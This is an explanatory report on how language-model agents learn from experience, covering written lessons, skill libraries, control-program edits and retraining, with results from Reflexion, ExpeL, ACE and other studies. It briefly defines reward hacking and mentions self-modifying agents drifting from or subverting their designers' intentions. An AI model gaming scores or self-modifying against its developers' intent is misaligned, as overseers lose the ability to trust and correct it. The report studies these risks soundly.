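# Verbal, Procedural and Structural Learning from Experience in Language-Model Agents

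## Language-model agents and what it means for one to learn

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop, lets it act through tools, and feeds the results back to it. OpenAI's Codex, which edits code and runs commands on a user's computer, is one example; other agents browse websites, handle email or play games. Most agents start each task with no memory of the previous one. Researchers are trying to build agents that improve from experience by writing lessons in text, storing reusable skills, or changing their own program or the model inside it. An agent that modifies itself could improve without waiting for its developers, but it could also drift away from what they intended.

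### The model and the scaffold

At its simplest, a language model takes in text and produces text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a sampling procedure uses those probabilities to pick one, and the process repeats with the chosen token added to the text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", which could continue with "market" or "beach". The same input can therefore produce different outputs, which is one reason a second try at a failed task sometimes succeeds.

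The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers usually stop changing the weights once a model goes into use, and researchers then call the model frozen. Running a frozen model doesn't change it, so Sumers and colleagues describe language models as stateless. If a user gives a name in one call and asks for it in the next, the model can answer only if the second input includes the first exchange.

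Something outside the model has to do that repeating. Everything in an agent except the model is its scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold, and divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The control logic determines when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with its output.

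The choice of scaffold can change one model's score greatly and another's hardly at all. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran two models on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 4.6 points out of 100 inside Codex and 21.1 inside a scaffold designed for visual games. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 44.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 43.3 inside the visual-game scaffold.

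### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a billing program that fails one of its tests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex handles a request of this kind, and most agents follow roughly the same steps:

1. The control program builds the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
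2. It sends the context to the model, which returns more text.
3. It parses that output to see whether it holds a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it is a request to run the tests.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It appends the result to the context. One test expected 1 March and got 3 January.

The loop then repeats with the longer context. The next output might be a request to open the file that reads dates, and the one after that a request to edit it. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request.

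Codex sends the whole conversation with every call to the model. If each cycle adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth call carries about 10,000, and the ten calls together carry 55,000. The model's context window also limits how much text it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Later calls cannot use a detail the shorter version omits unless it is saved in a file.

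### Experience and feedback

An agent's experience consists of trajectories and of feedback on them. A trajectory is the record of one attempt. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is an output of the model, and each later $o_t$ is what came back from the environment. In that paper's set-up the feedback is a single number, $R(\tau)$, which arrives when the attempt ends. An agent that took fifty actions and failed gets no direct sign of which one was the mistake.

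The evaluator is whatever produces the score. In programming it is usually a set of tests, which are easy to run and repeatable but catch only what their writers thought to check. Games and simulations have built-in rewards, such as points or profit. People can rate an attempt, correct it, or say which of two answers they prefer. When none of these is available, the model can judge its own work.

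On the evidence so far, self-judgement is the weakest of these sources. In Reflexion, a model reviews its answer and tries again if it finds the answer wrong. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested this method on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, which judged itself correct on every question and so never tried again. Larger models do better, but *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) still found a model's verdicts on web-browsing attempts too noisy for its experiments and supplied the true outcomes instead. A final message can also look right when the work behind it is wrong. Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office tasks, therefore checks the tool calls and the files the agent produced as well as its closing statement.

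### How training changes the weights

An agent can store what it learns from experience in its scaffold or its weights. Adding to the scaffold can be as simple as writing a text file. Changing the weights requires training, usually fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. For an agent, an example might be a context paired with the output that led to success in it. The training program measures how improbable the model makes the desired output, a quantity called the loss, $L$. It then works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

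$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many steps, the model produces outputs like those in the training examples when the context is similar. The model learns only from good examples, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, because nothing in the method pushes it away from bad ones. New training can also damage old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, unless developers mix in some of the earlier training data.

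In reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts. Training then makes the outputs in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task, as *TRACE* (2026) explains. Say an agent makes eight attempts and two pass, for an average score of 0.25. Each pass then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before some rescaling, and the weights move accordingly. The scores may come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on pairs of answers that people have compared. They may also come from a program that checks the answer, which is harder to fool. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents such checks as an attempt to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score's designers wanted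 it to measure. They work best where a program can recognise a correct result, as in mathematics and code. (Many authors count reinforcement learning as a kind of fine-tuning too, and call the imitation of examples "supervised" fine-tuning.)

### When an agent has learned

The agent in the billing example changed course after reading a test report, but only its context grew; its weights and scaffold stayed the same. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) counts such adaptation within a task as a form of self-improvement. Ren and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires a durable change to the weights or scaffold. The stricter definition is more helpful here because, under the looser one, almost any agent that reads an error message would count as having learned.

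To say that an agent has learned, one should be able to show that a change in the agent persists, that it helps on tasks the agent has not yet seen, and that it improves performance more than using the same computation to retry would.

**Persistence.** Suppose the agent repairs the billing program after finding out that one supplier writes dates with the day first. The next morning it gets a similar task in a new session, misreads the same supplier's dates, and spends another hour finding out why. It would have avoided the second mistake if it had added a line about date formats to a file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich et al., 2026) used GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need web search, code and file reading, to measure the difference between recovering from a mistake and remembering it. Giving the agent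 three tries at each of 165 tasks raised the share it solved by 10.9 percentage points, but the agent was just as likely to fail the same way in a later session. A scaffold can preserve the conversation from task to task, but only until it exceeds what the model can read at once. The full record of the agent's failures and reflections on GAIA was more than ten times that limit.

To measure the effect of retained experience, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run the same system twice on each problem, once with its past experience and once from a fresh start, and subtract:

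$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with experience}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}$$

This separates learning from ability, because a strong model may score well on every problem without having learned from the earlier ones. The best system tested, in June 2026, captured 25.4% of the improvement open to it. The difference can also be negative. In *No Reset* (2026), agents that worked through tasks without a restart reused their earlier scripts, but they also carried forward unchecked assumptions, and some models became less accurate. Small differences may be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues ran one agent three times on the same 180 web tasks with no memory, its best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart.

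**Unseen tasks.** An agent might work through fifty spreadsheet problems and write a note after each failure. One note reads "the answer to problem 17 is in column F". Another reads "look for hidden columns before adding up a total". Both raise the score when the agent repeats the same fifty problems, but only the note about hidden columns is useful on a new problem.

Researchers therefore hold back some tasks for testing. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their own scaffolds using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, chose the best revision on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. Kansal and colleagues instead trained lessons into small add-on sets of weights. Lessons from the easier GAIA tasks raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points. Those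 harder tasks still came from the same benchmark, and working with a new employer's files might be more difficult.

**More than retries would give.** Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks at the first attempt. Its developer has it study its failures and rewrite its notes, which uses as much computation as four further attempts at every task, and it then solves 55. That looks like progress until someone runs the original agent five times on each task and keeps any attempt that passes the tests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts solve a share

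$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

of the tasks, which for $p = 0.4$ and $k = 5$ is 92%.

Real agents succeed less often over repeated attempts than this formula predicts because their failures are not independent. On Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.6% for single attempts. The formula would predict 99.6% for five attempts, but the measured rate was 82.0%. The agent fails some tasks nearly every time, and learning could do better than retrying on those tasks, but it didn't in this experiment. Five rounds of scaffold revision raised the single-attempt rate to only 69.7%, and the agent solved only 79.0% of tasks even when success on any of the five attempts counted.

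Mirzaei made the same kind of comparison for methods in which a model plans, criticises its answers, reflects on them or debates with copies of itself. Three rounds of self-criticism take seven calls to the model, so the fair baseline is to generate seven separate answers and keep the most common one. Across 36 comparisons with equal numbers of calls, no method reliably beat this baseline, and all 18 in which the model inspected its own output did worse. The models were small, the questions were mathematical, and no outside feedback was available, so the result doesn't rule out gains for a large model that can run tests.

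An agent uses compute for retries on every task but learns a lesson only once, so one could reasonably object to counting compute this way. If learning a lesson takes as much compute as 200 attempts, that is a lot for ten tasks but very little for ten thousand. The objection holds only if the lesson carries over to those later tasks, and the revised scaffolds on Terminal-Bench did no better on new tasks, even without counting the compute used to revise them.

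Other experiments seem more favorable to learning. The agent of Kansal and colleagues solved 55.8% of GAIA tasks with an average of 2.1 attempts per task. The unmodified agent needed six attempts to match that result, although this comparison leaves out the computation used for reflection and training. Experience may also improve speed more than quality. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of machine-learning problems, mostly with half an hour for each. Agents that kept their earlier work led fresh copies of themselves by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale after a quarter of the time, and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

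Letting agents revise their own scaffolds as they played beat retrying most clearly in the ARC-AGI-3 games. With the same budget of actions, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. However, Wang and colleagues had the agents adapt to each game separately, so these scores don't show whether a scaffold revised for one game would help in another.

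## Verbal, procedural and structural learning defined

An agent can store what it learns in any of four parts, which one can write as

$$A = (V, L, C, W)$$

$V$ is the text store: notes, standing instructions, saved examples and any other lasting text that the model reads as advice or example. $L$ is the skill library, a stock of procedures for types of task, such as a script that runs a set of tests. $C$ is the control program, which runs the loop, and $W$ is the weights. (This $L$ has nothing to do with the loss in training, and $W$ is what Ren and colleagues write as $\theta$. Their scaffold $\Sigma$ is $V$, $L$ and $C$ together.)

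Verbal learning changes $V$, procedural learning changes $L$, and structural learning changes $C$ or $W$. In each case something proposes a new version of the agent, $\tilde{A}$, and something decides whether to keep it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write this as

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the proposal passes} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

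The decision may rest with a set of tests or a person, and some agents simply keep every note they write.

Zhou and colleagues also separate changes to the agent from changes to what it works on. An agent that repairs a billing program changes the program but not $A$. By this criterion, even AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, is solving a task rather than modifying itself when it finds one.

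### One failure and four repairs

Suppose a company keeps several programs in one repository, each with its tests in its own folder. An agent tries to fix the billing program, runs the tests from the top folder and sees them pass, but these are old tests that don't cover the billing code. The user complains that the billing tests still fail. The agent could learn from this trajectory and feedback in four ways.

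Writing a note takes the least compute. The control program shows the model the trajectory and the complaint, and the model writes: "Run the billing tests from the billing folder. The tests in the top folder cover something else." The control program adds this to a file that it loads at the start of every session. If the file grows too large to load in full, the agent can search it for lessons that resemble the current task and load only those, as *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes. Writing the note takes one call to the model. The note then adds about 25 tokens to every later call, or 2,500 tokens over a task with a hundred calls. Anyone who can open the file can read, correct or delete the note. But the note is only advice, and the model may overlook it in a long context, or read it and still run the tests from the top folder.

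Some notes also go out of date when the company switches to another model. A note about where the billing tests are stays true because it describes the repository. A note such as "Check the folder twice before running anything" addresses one model's weakness, which the next model may not share. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) draws this distinction and recommends that an agent built on a different model recheck everything it inherits except facts about the environment.

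The agent could instead save a script that finds the tests nearest to the files it has just edited, moves to that folder and runs them. The model decides whether to call the script, but once it does, the computer executes every step. The agent has to write and debug the script, and someone has to update it if the company rearranges its folders, but using it takes only a few tokens. Deleting the file undoes the change if no other skill calls it. A programmer can read the script and test it without running the model, and such a test is impossible with a note. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), skills stored as files are human-readable and versionable, so different agents and models can share them.

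A third option is for the agent to edit its own loop. Whenever the model asks to run tests, the edited control program works out the right folder and runs them there. This code runs in every cycle, so the model cannot overlook it as it might overlook a note, but an error in the code also reaches every task. If another project keeps its tests in the top folder, the agent will run the wrong ones, and the model may have no way to override the choice. A worse mistake, such as breaking the code that parses the model's output, would stop the agent from doing anything, including repairing itself. The edit may take a minute to write, but checking it properly means running the agent again on a broad set of tasks. A programmer can read the changed lines, but it is hard to predict what even ten lines will do across hundreds of tasks. Undoing the edit is simple if someone has kept the old version where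 the agent can't damage it.

Lastly, a developer could retrain the model, or the agent could do so if it has access to the weights and to training tools. The training data might be a few hundred trajectories in which the agent looked for the right folder before it ran any tests. With luck the habit carries over to repositories that the agent has never seen, and no later call has to spend tokens on a reminder. The price is the computation, the work of collecting the data, and another round of evaluation in case training has damaged something else. Nobody can open the model and read the lesson, because no single weight holds it. People can only test how the model behaves. To undo the change, they have to go back to the earlier weights, and they lose whatever else the model has learned since. (Small add-on sets of weights, like those Kansal and colleagues trained, are easier to remove.)

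The note is probably enough for a fact about one repository. The script makes more sense if the task comes up every day, and editing the loop makes more sense if the model keeps failing to follow the note. Retraining makes sense only if the agent makes this kind of mistake everywhere. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar order of depth. Deeper changes influence more of the agent's decisions and are harder to reverse or to connect with a particular result. They add that a deeper change doesn't necessarily help, and the commercial coding agents they looked at mostly stay with files people can inspect and scaffolds people can edit.

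### Other uses of the three words

The grouping into verbal, procedural and structural learning is useful but not standard, and no published classification seems to use the three words together. The nearest match, *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, sorts earlier work into a memory level, a workflow level and an architecture-and-code level. The memory level includes Reflexion, in which an agent writes lessons to itself after a failure. The workflow level includes agents that extract reusable routines, and the architecture-and-code level includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own program. These levels match changes to $V$, $L$ and $C$ fairly well, though structural learning also includes changes to $W$.

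Some researchers use these terms differently. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call learning verbal whenever the feedback is in natural language, even if it ends up changing the weights. If a reviewer writes that answer A is better than answer B because it handles an unusual case, and a developer then trains the model to prefer A, they would count this as verbal. This report counts it as structural because it classifies learning by where the lesson is stored, which in this case is the weights. The use of "procedural" varies too. *ScienceBuddy* (2026) applies "procedural adaptation" to both Reflexion's written lessons and automated searches over scaffold code, which this report classifies as verbal and structural learning respectively. It is therefore safer to check which part of the agent changed than to rely on the label.

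### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

The best-known alternative is CoALA, a framework Sumers and colleagues proposed in 2023. They took its categories from cognitive architectures, an older kind of AI program modelled on theories of human thought. One of these, Soar, has three long-term memories. Episodic memory records what the program did, semantic memory holds facts about the world, and procedural memory holds rules of the form "if this condition is true, take this action". Soar can add rules of its own, which effectively updates its source code.

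CoALA applies the same three categories to language-model agents. In the billing example, the record of the failed session would go into episodic memory, and the fact that the billing tests are in the billing folder would go into semantic memory. Three of the four repairs (the script, the loop and the weights) are procedural. The script and the loop are procedural because they are code that determines what the agent does, and the weights are because they contain know-how that nobody has written down.

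Sumers and colleagues warn that writing to procedural memory is "significantly riskier" than writing to the other two, since it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. This seems too broad as a claim about all procedural memory. A script that runs the billing tests does nothing until the model calls it, whereas an edit to the loop affects every task. A false note that the model acts on in every session can also do more harm than a good script. Sumers and colleagues do distinguish scripts from edits to the loop in their more detailed discussion, where they note that agents at the time wrote only skills for acting on the outside world, and single out changes to the learning and decision-making procedures as risky for both function and alignment.

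In 2023 they knew of no agent that made changes of that last kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine now makes such changes, and *ScienceBuddy* describes another agent that does, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for modifying the agent can itself be edited.

The division into $V$, $L$, $C$ and $W$ departs from CoALA in two ways. It combines episodic and semantic memory, because an agent uses both by putting text in the model's context, and both are easy to read and delete. It also splits procedural memory into skills, control program and weights, because these differ in how far a mistake spreads and how easily someone can find and reverse it. CoALA's single procedural category is too coarse for judging whether self-modification is feasible and safe, but its categories are better for asking what kind of knowledge an agent has. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) still builds on them,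 while arguing that at least some procedural knowledge should take an explicit form that people can inspect and modify.

### Other classifications

Several recent surveys sort changes by the part of the agent they affect, and their categories line up reasonably well with the four parts.

| Part | Sumers and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* | Zhou and colleagues |
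|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$, text store | Episodic and semantic memory | Prompts and memory | Context | Assets (memory, context) |
| $L$, skill library | Procedural memory (code for actions) | Mostly tools | Tools | Assets (skills, tools) |
| $C$, control program | Procedural memory (code for decisions) | Control logic | Architecture | Architecture |
| $W$, weights | Procedural memory (implicit) | Model | Models | Model parameters |

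Ren and colleagues mainly distinguish changes to the model from changes to the scaffold, which they argue are faster and easier to reverse but less stable. This is a good starting point, but it puts a one-line note in the same class as a rewritten control program. They also describe a skill as a reusable change that can fall on either side of this division, because an agent may store it as a tool, a set of instructions, a memory entry or even a change to the weights.

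*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* classifies changes by what changes, when, and how. The "what" is the column in the table. The "when" distinguishes changes during a task from changes between tasks, and the "how" covers learning from rewards, from demonstrations, and from a population of competing agents. These questions are independent. The agent in the example could write its note as soon as it noticed the mistake, or wait until it had seen the same problem in three repositories. Zhou and colleagues point out that an early change draws on fresh but possibly incomplete evidence, while waiting allows better checks but delays the benefit. A single system can also change several parts at once. The survey marks Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent best known for its library of reusable skills, as changing its context, tools and architecture. The terms "verbal", "procedural" and "structural" therefore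 describe particular changes more accurately than whole agents.

Another approach is to grade how much an agent does without people. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has five levels:

1. People make every change.
2. The agent suggests changes, and people check and apply them.
3. The agent proposes, tests and applies changes by itself, but its method of improvement stays fixed.
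4. The agent can also rewrite its method of improvement, within a limited domain.
5. The agent can do this across a broad and changing range of domains.

Level 3 can include agents that write and check their own notes, rewrite their control program, or retrain their model, so an agent's level shows little about how much damage a bad change could do. The levels are more useful for describing recursive self-improvement, in which improvements also make the system better at producing further improvements, because the method of improvement becomes open to change between level 3 and level 4. In the four-part notation, that method is usually part of $C$, unless it runs as a separate program outside the agent.

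*Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) orders stored experience by how much it condenses the original record. A raw trajectory has a compression ratio of 1:1. Episodic memories are 5 to 20 times shorter than the original, skills 50 to 500 times shorter, and general rules at least 1,000 times shorter. In the paper's example, an agent that keeps 1,000 episodes of about 500 tokens each has 500,000 tokens to search. The same experience might fit into 5,000 tokens of skills or 500 tokens of rules.

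This ordering does not match the division between $V$ and $L$. A memory of last Tuesday's failed test run and the rule "always check results against the source data" are both text that the model reads as advice, but the spectrum places skills between them. Zhang and colleagues leave out training, but they do point out, as the billing example did, that people can read and edit a rule in the scaffold but not one that training has put into the weights.

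They also argue that more condensed experience transfers better to new tasks. The evidence is mixed because it comes from separate studies on different benchmarks, and they acknowledge that nobody has compared the same experience at different levels of compression. The quality of a summary evidently matters as well as its length. In one study they cite, which used SkillsBench, a benchmark for testing whether skills help agents, skills curated by people raised success by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that models wrote for themselves gave no gain.

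Classifications vary partly because researchers work separately. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,136 references in 22 papers and found that papers on agent memory cited work on skills in 4 of 566 references, while papers on skills cited work on memory in 7 of 570.

### Borderline cases

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the control program puts at the start of the context. Sumers and colleagues count a change to a prompt template as a change to the agent's code. A DeepLearning.AI lesson, *email assistant with semantic + episodic + procedural memory*, classes system prompts as procedural memory because they explain how to do things. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* groups prompts with memory and notes that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. The survey's grouping fits better here, because a rewritten system prompt is still text that the model reads and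 may fail to follow. Rewriting it is therefore verbal learning. If the agent changes the code that assembles the prompt, for instance to load ten notes instead of five, the learning is structural. Verbal learning can still be risky, because a bad sentence in the system prompt affects every task. An edit to the prompt deserves as much testing as an edit to the loop.

Skills written in prose are now common, but they are harder to classify. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) describes skills as documents in which experts write down procedural knowledge. Such a document belongs in $L$ if it explains how to carry out a type of task and the agent fetches it when a task of that type comes up. For example, "The billing tests are in the billing folder" is a note, while "To test a change, find the nearest test folder, go there, run the tests and read the failures"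 is a skill. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes the short corrective rules that Reflexion writes. The exact boundary matters little, because the model interprets the text either way and can skip a step. The difference between a skill that the model follows and one that the computer executes matters more for reliability.

An agent may also keep old trajectories and show them to the model as worked examples. This changes $V$, so it is verbal learning, even if the examples are all code. If a developer uses the same trajectories to fine-tune the model, the learning is structural. Merely saving them is not learning, because the agent does no better until it uses them.

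A new tool counts as procedural learning if the agent makes it from experience and keeps it for later tasks. A script discarded at the end of the session doesn't count. If the agent has to rewrite its control program before it can use a new tool, that rewrite is structural learning. Ren and colleagues describe skills that act on the agent itself, for example by reorganizing its notes or patching its scaffold. Saving a skill that patches the scaffold is procedural learning, but running it is structural learning, and from then on a small addition to the library can change the whole agent.

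Routine training by a developer changes $W$, but it isn't necessarily learning from the agent's experience. An agent that switches to a new model trained on textbooks and other people's code may improve greatly without learning anything from its own attempts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* excludes such training for this reason. Training the model on the agent's own trajectories is structural learning, even if the developer does it. It is structural self-modification only if the agent itself proposes or makes the change, for example by choosing the training examples or starting the training run. An agent that drafts an edit to its own loop and waits for a programmer to approve it also meets this definition, although *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* would put it at level 2 and call it a precursor to self-improvement.

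## Verbal learning: lessons the agent writes to itself

The best-known form of verbal learning is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). When the agent fails a task, the model writes a few sentences about what went wrong, and the control program adds them to the model's context for the next attempt. Researchers have since worked on the harder problem of writing lessons that also help on tasks the agent has never seen.

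### Retrying a task with a note

Reflexion has three roles, all of which a language model can fill. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model explains the failure. Trial $t$ goes like this:

1. The actor attempts the task with the memory $m_t$ in its context, which produces a trajectory $\tau_t$.
2. The evaluator computes a score, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$. If the score counts as a success, the loop ends.
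3. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the memory, and writes a reflection $s_t$.
4. The control program adds $s_t$ to the memory. If there are now more than $\Omega$ reflections, it drops the oldest.
5. The environment resets, and trial $t+1$ begins.

Shinn and colleagues usually set $\Omega$ between 1 and 3, because their models couldn't read much text at once.

One test environment was ALFWorld, a simulated house that the agent explores by typing commands. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it attributed the failure to the order of its search and wrote, "I will go to desk 1, find the lamp". The second trial took three actions.

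The agent misdiagnosed its mistake, which was to walk away from a lamp it had already seen. The note still worked because it recorded where the lamp was, but that information is useless in any other room.

Using GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 trials. This was 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting, which stopped improving after about six trials. With GPT-4, Reflexion raised the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 80.1% to 91.0%, a record at the time. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Letting it write and run its own tests without reflecting made no difference, but with both tests and reflection it solved 68%. The model apparently did better when it had to put into words why a program was wrong before trying again.

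Reflexion didn't help everywhere. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, the score on HumanEval stayed at 26%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent wrote such unhelpful reflections that Shinn and colleagues ended the experiment after four trials. Because the agent always retries the task it just failed, even the good results are weak evidence of how it would do on unseen tasks.

### Lessons for unseen tasks

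*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares its agent to a student who works through practice problems, draws conclusions from them, and then takes the exam once. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks, retrying after each failure as in Reflexion, and keeps all the trajectories. It then has both a failed and a successful attempt for many of the tasks.

A model then reads these pairs, as well as groups of successes from different tasks, and edits a shared list of insights. It can add an insight, which starts with a count of two. It can also reword an insight or vote for it, which adds one to the count, or vote against it, which subtracts one. The agent deletes any insight whose count reaches zero, so a bad inference doesn't stay on the list for long if later evidence contradicts it. On a new task, the agent reads the whole list and the successful trajectories from the most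 similar training tasks, and it gets one attempt.

One insight from ALFWorld was to consider an item's usual use when looking for it. The agent had been searching drawers and counters for a pan, but with this insight in its context, it went straight to the stove.

Zhao and colleagues compared ExpeL with ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and keeps no lessons. Both used GPT-3.5 to act. ExpeL solved 59% of ALFWorld tasks, against 40% for ReAct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 39% against 28%. Reflexion reached 54% on ALFWorld and 40% on HotpotQA with three retries per task, so one attempt with general lessons did about as well as four attempts with lessons about the task itself. Some of the learning also carried over to FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. After GPT-4 adapted the HotpotQA lessons using a few FEVER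 examples, ExpeL scored 70% there, against 63% for ReAct.

The quality of the lessons depended a lot on who wrote them and from what material. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 32% when GPT-3.5 wrote the insights instead of GPT-4, the same as with insights that the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes. Adding the agent's own Reflexion notes to the source material lowered the score to 29%, barely above the score with no lessons. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of those notes contained invented explanations. The example of the mug and the lamp suggests how this might happen, since a note can help one retry succeed and still be false as a general account of what went wrong.

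ExpeL combines written insights with old trajectories. Used alone, insights did better than trajectories on HotpotQA (36% against 31%) but worse on ALFWorld (50% against 55%). *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) uses no written insights. Its agent saves every successful trajectory to use as a worked example. This raised success on ALFWorld from 73% to 89%, on the crafting game Wordcraft from 55% to 64%, and on database queries in InterCode-SQL from 75% to 79%. Selecting the better databases of trajectories and the more useful examples raised ALFWorld success to 93%.

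Saved examples help less when tasks vary more. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) tested them on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 applications and 101 tools. The agent scored 46.4% with raw trajectories in its context and 48.3% without them. Saved examples probably work better on ALFWorld because it has only six types of task, all built from the same few commands, so an agent can do well by imitating them. A long Gaia2 record of someone else's calendar appointments gives the agent much less to imitate.

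Writing a short lesson after every attempt did work on Gaia2. Allard and colleagues dropped the retries on which ExpeL depends, because outside a benchmark an agent often can't repeat a task. It can't take back an email, for instance. Their agent writes one lesson per attempt, successful or not, containing an analysis of the outcome, a trigger and an action. In one attempt, it tried to email "Sergei Kuznetsov" by name and got an error. The lesson's trigger is having to send an email with only a list of names, and its action is to look up and check each address in the contacts first.

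Gaia2 suits this question because its data come in separate "universes" that share the same applications but have entirely different contacts, files and appointments, so a note of someone's address in one universe would be useless in another. The agent collected lessons from 244 tasks in eight universes, then attempted 76 tasks in two others with the 20 most relevant lessons in its context for each task. GPT-5-mini's average success rate rose from 48.3% to 56.1%. ExpeL reached 50.9% with the same model and tasks.

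Some of this gain may come from using a stronger model to pick the lessons. GPT-5.2 chose the 20 that GPT-5-mini read, and the average was 53.3% when a small text-matching model chose instead. The test set is also small enough for chance to affect the results. With the text-matching model choosing, success on search tasks was 57.1% with one lesson, 44.1% with two and 57.1% with three, a pattern that can hardly reflect the value of the second lesson. The improvement over no lessons is probably real, since it appeared in both types of task, but differences of two or three points between variants mean little.

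The lessons mostly made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on multi-step tasks and 10.6 on search tasks, while the share it solved at least once rose much less. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, overall success rose only from 36.7% to 38.0%. Success fell slightly in telecoms, where the agent has to talk users through repairs on their own devices.

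Allard and colleagues also tried letting the agent read its earlier lessons while it collected new ones. The agent did better on the training tasks, but its average on the new tasks dropped to 50.7%. They suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer of the naive mistakes that agents tend to make on new tasks, so it never writes the lessons that would have prevented them.

### Keeping a long list of lessons

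An agent can keep its accumulated lessons in order by having the model rewrite the whole file after each task, but a rewrite can discard most of what the file contained. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. An agent using a rewriting method called Dynamic Cheatsheet had built up 18,282 tokens of advice by step 60, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no advice. The paper calls this context collapse.

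Their own method, ACE, never asks the model to rewrite the file. The file is a list of short entries, and each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or done harm. After each task three roles come into play:

1. A generator, which has attempted the task, marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. A reflector reads the trajectory and draws lessons from it.
3. A curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries.

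Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates, so a careless edit can spoil one entry but not delete the rest.

Zhang and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in all three roles, so the advice did not come from a stronger model. On new AppWorld tasks, the agent's average across four success measures rose from 42.4% to 59.4% after it worked through a set of training tasks up to five times. It reached 57.2% without access to correct answers during training, because it could see whether its code ran. GEPA, a method that searches for one good prompt, reached 46.4% and needed 1,434 attempts, compared with 357 for ACE. Much of ACE's gain seems to come from accumulating itemised advice, since a version with no separate reflector and only one pass through the training tasks reached 55.1%.

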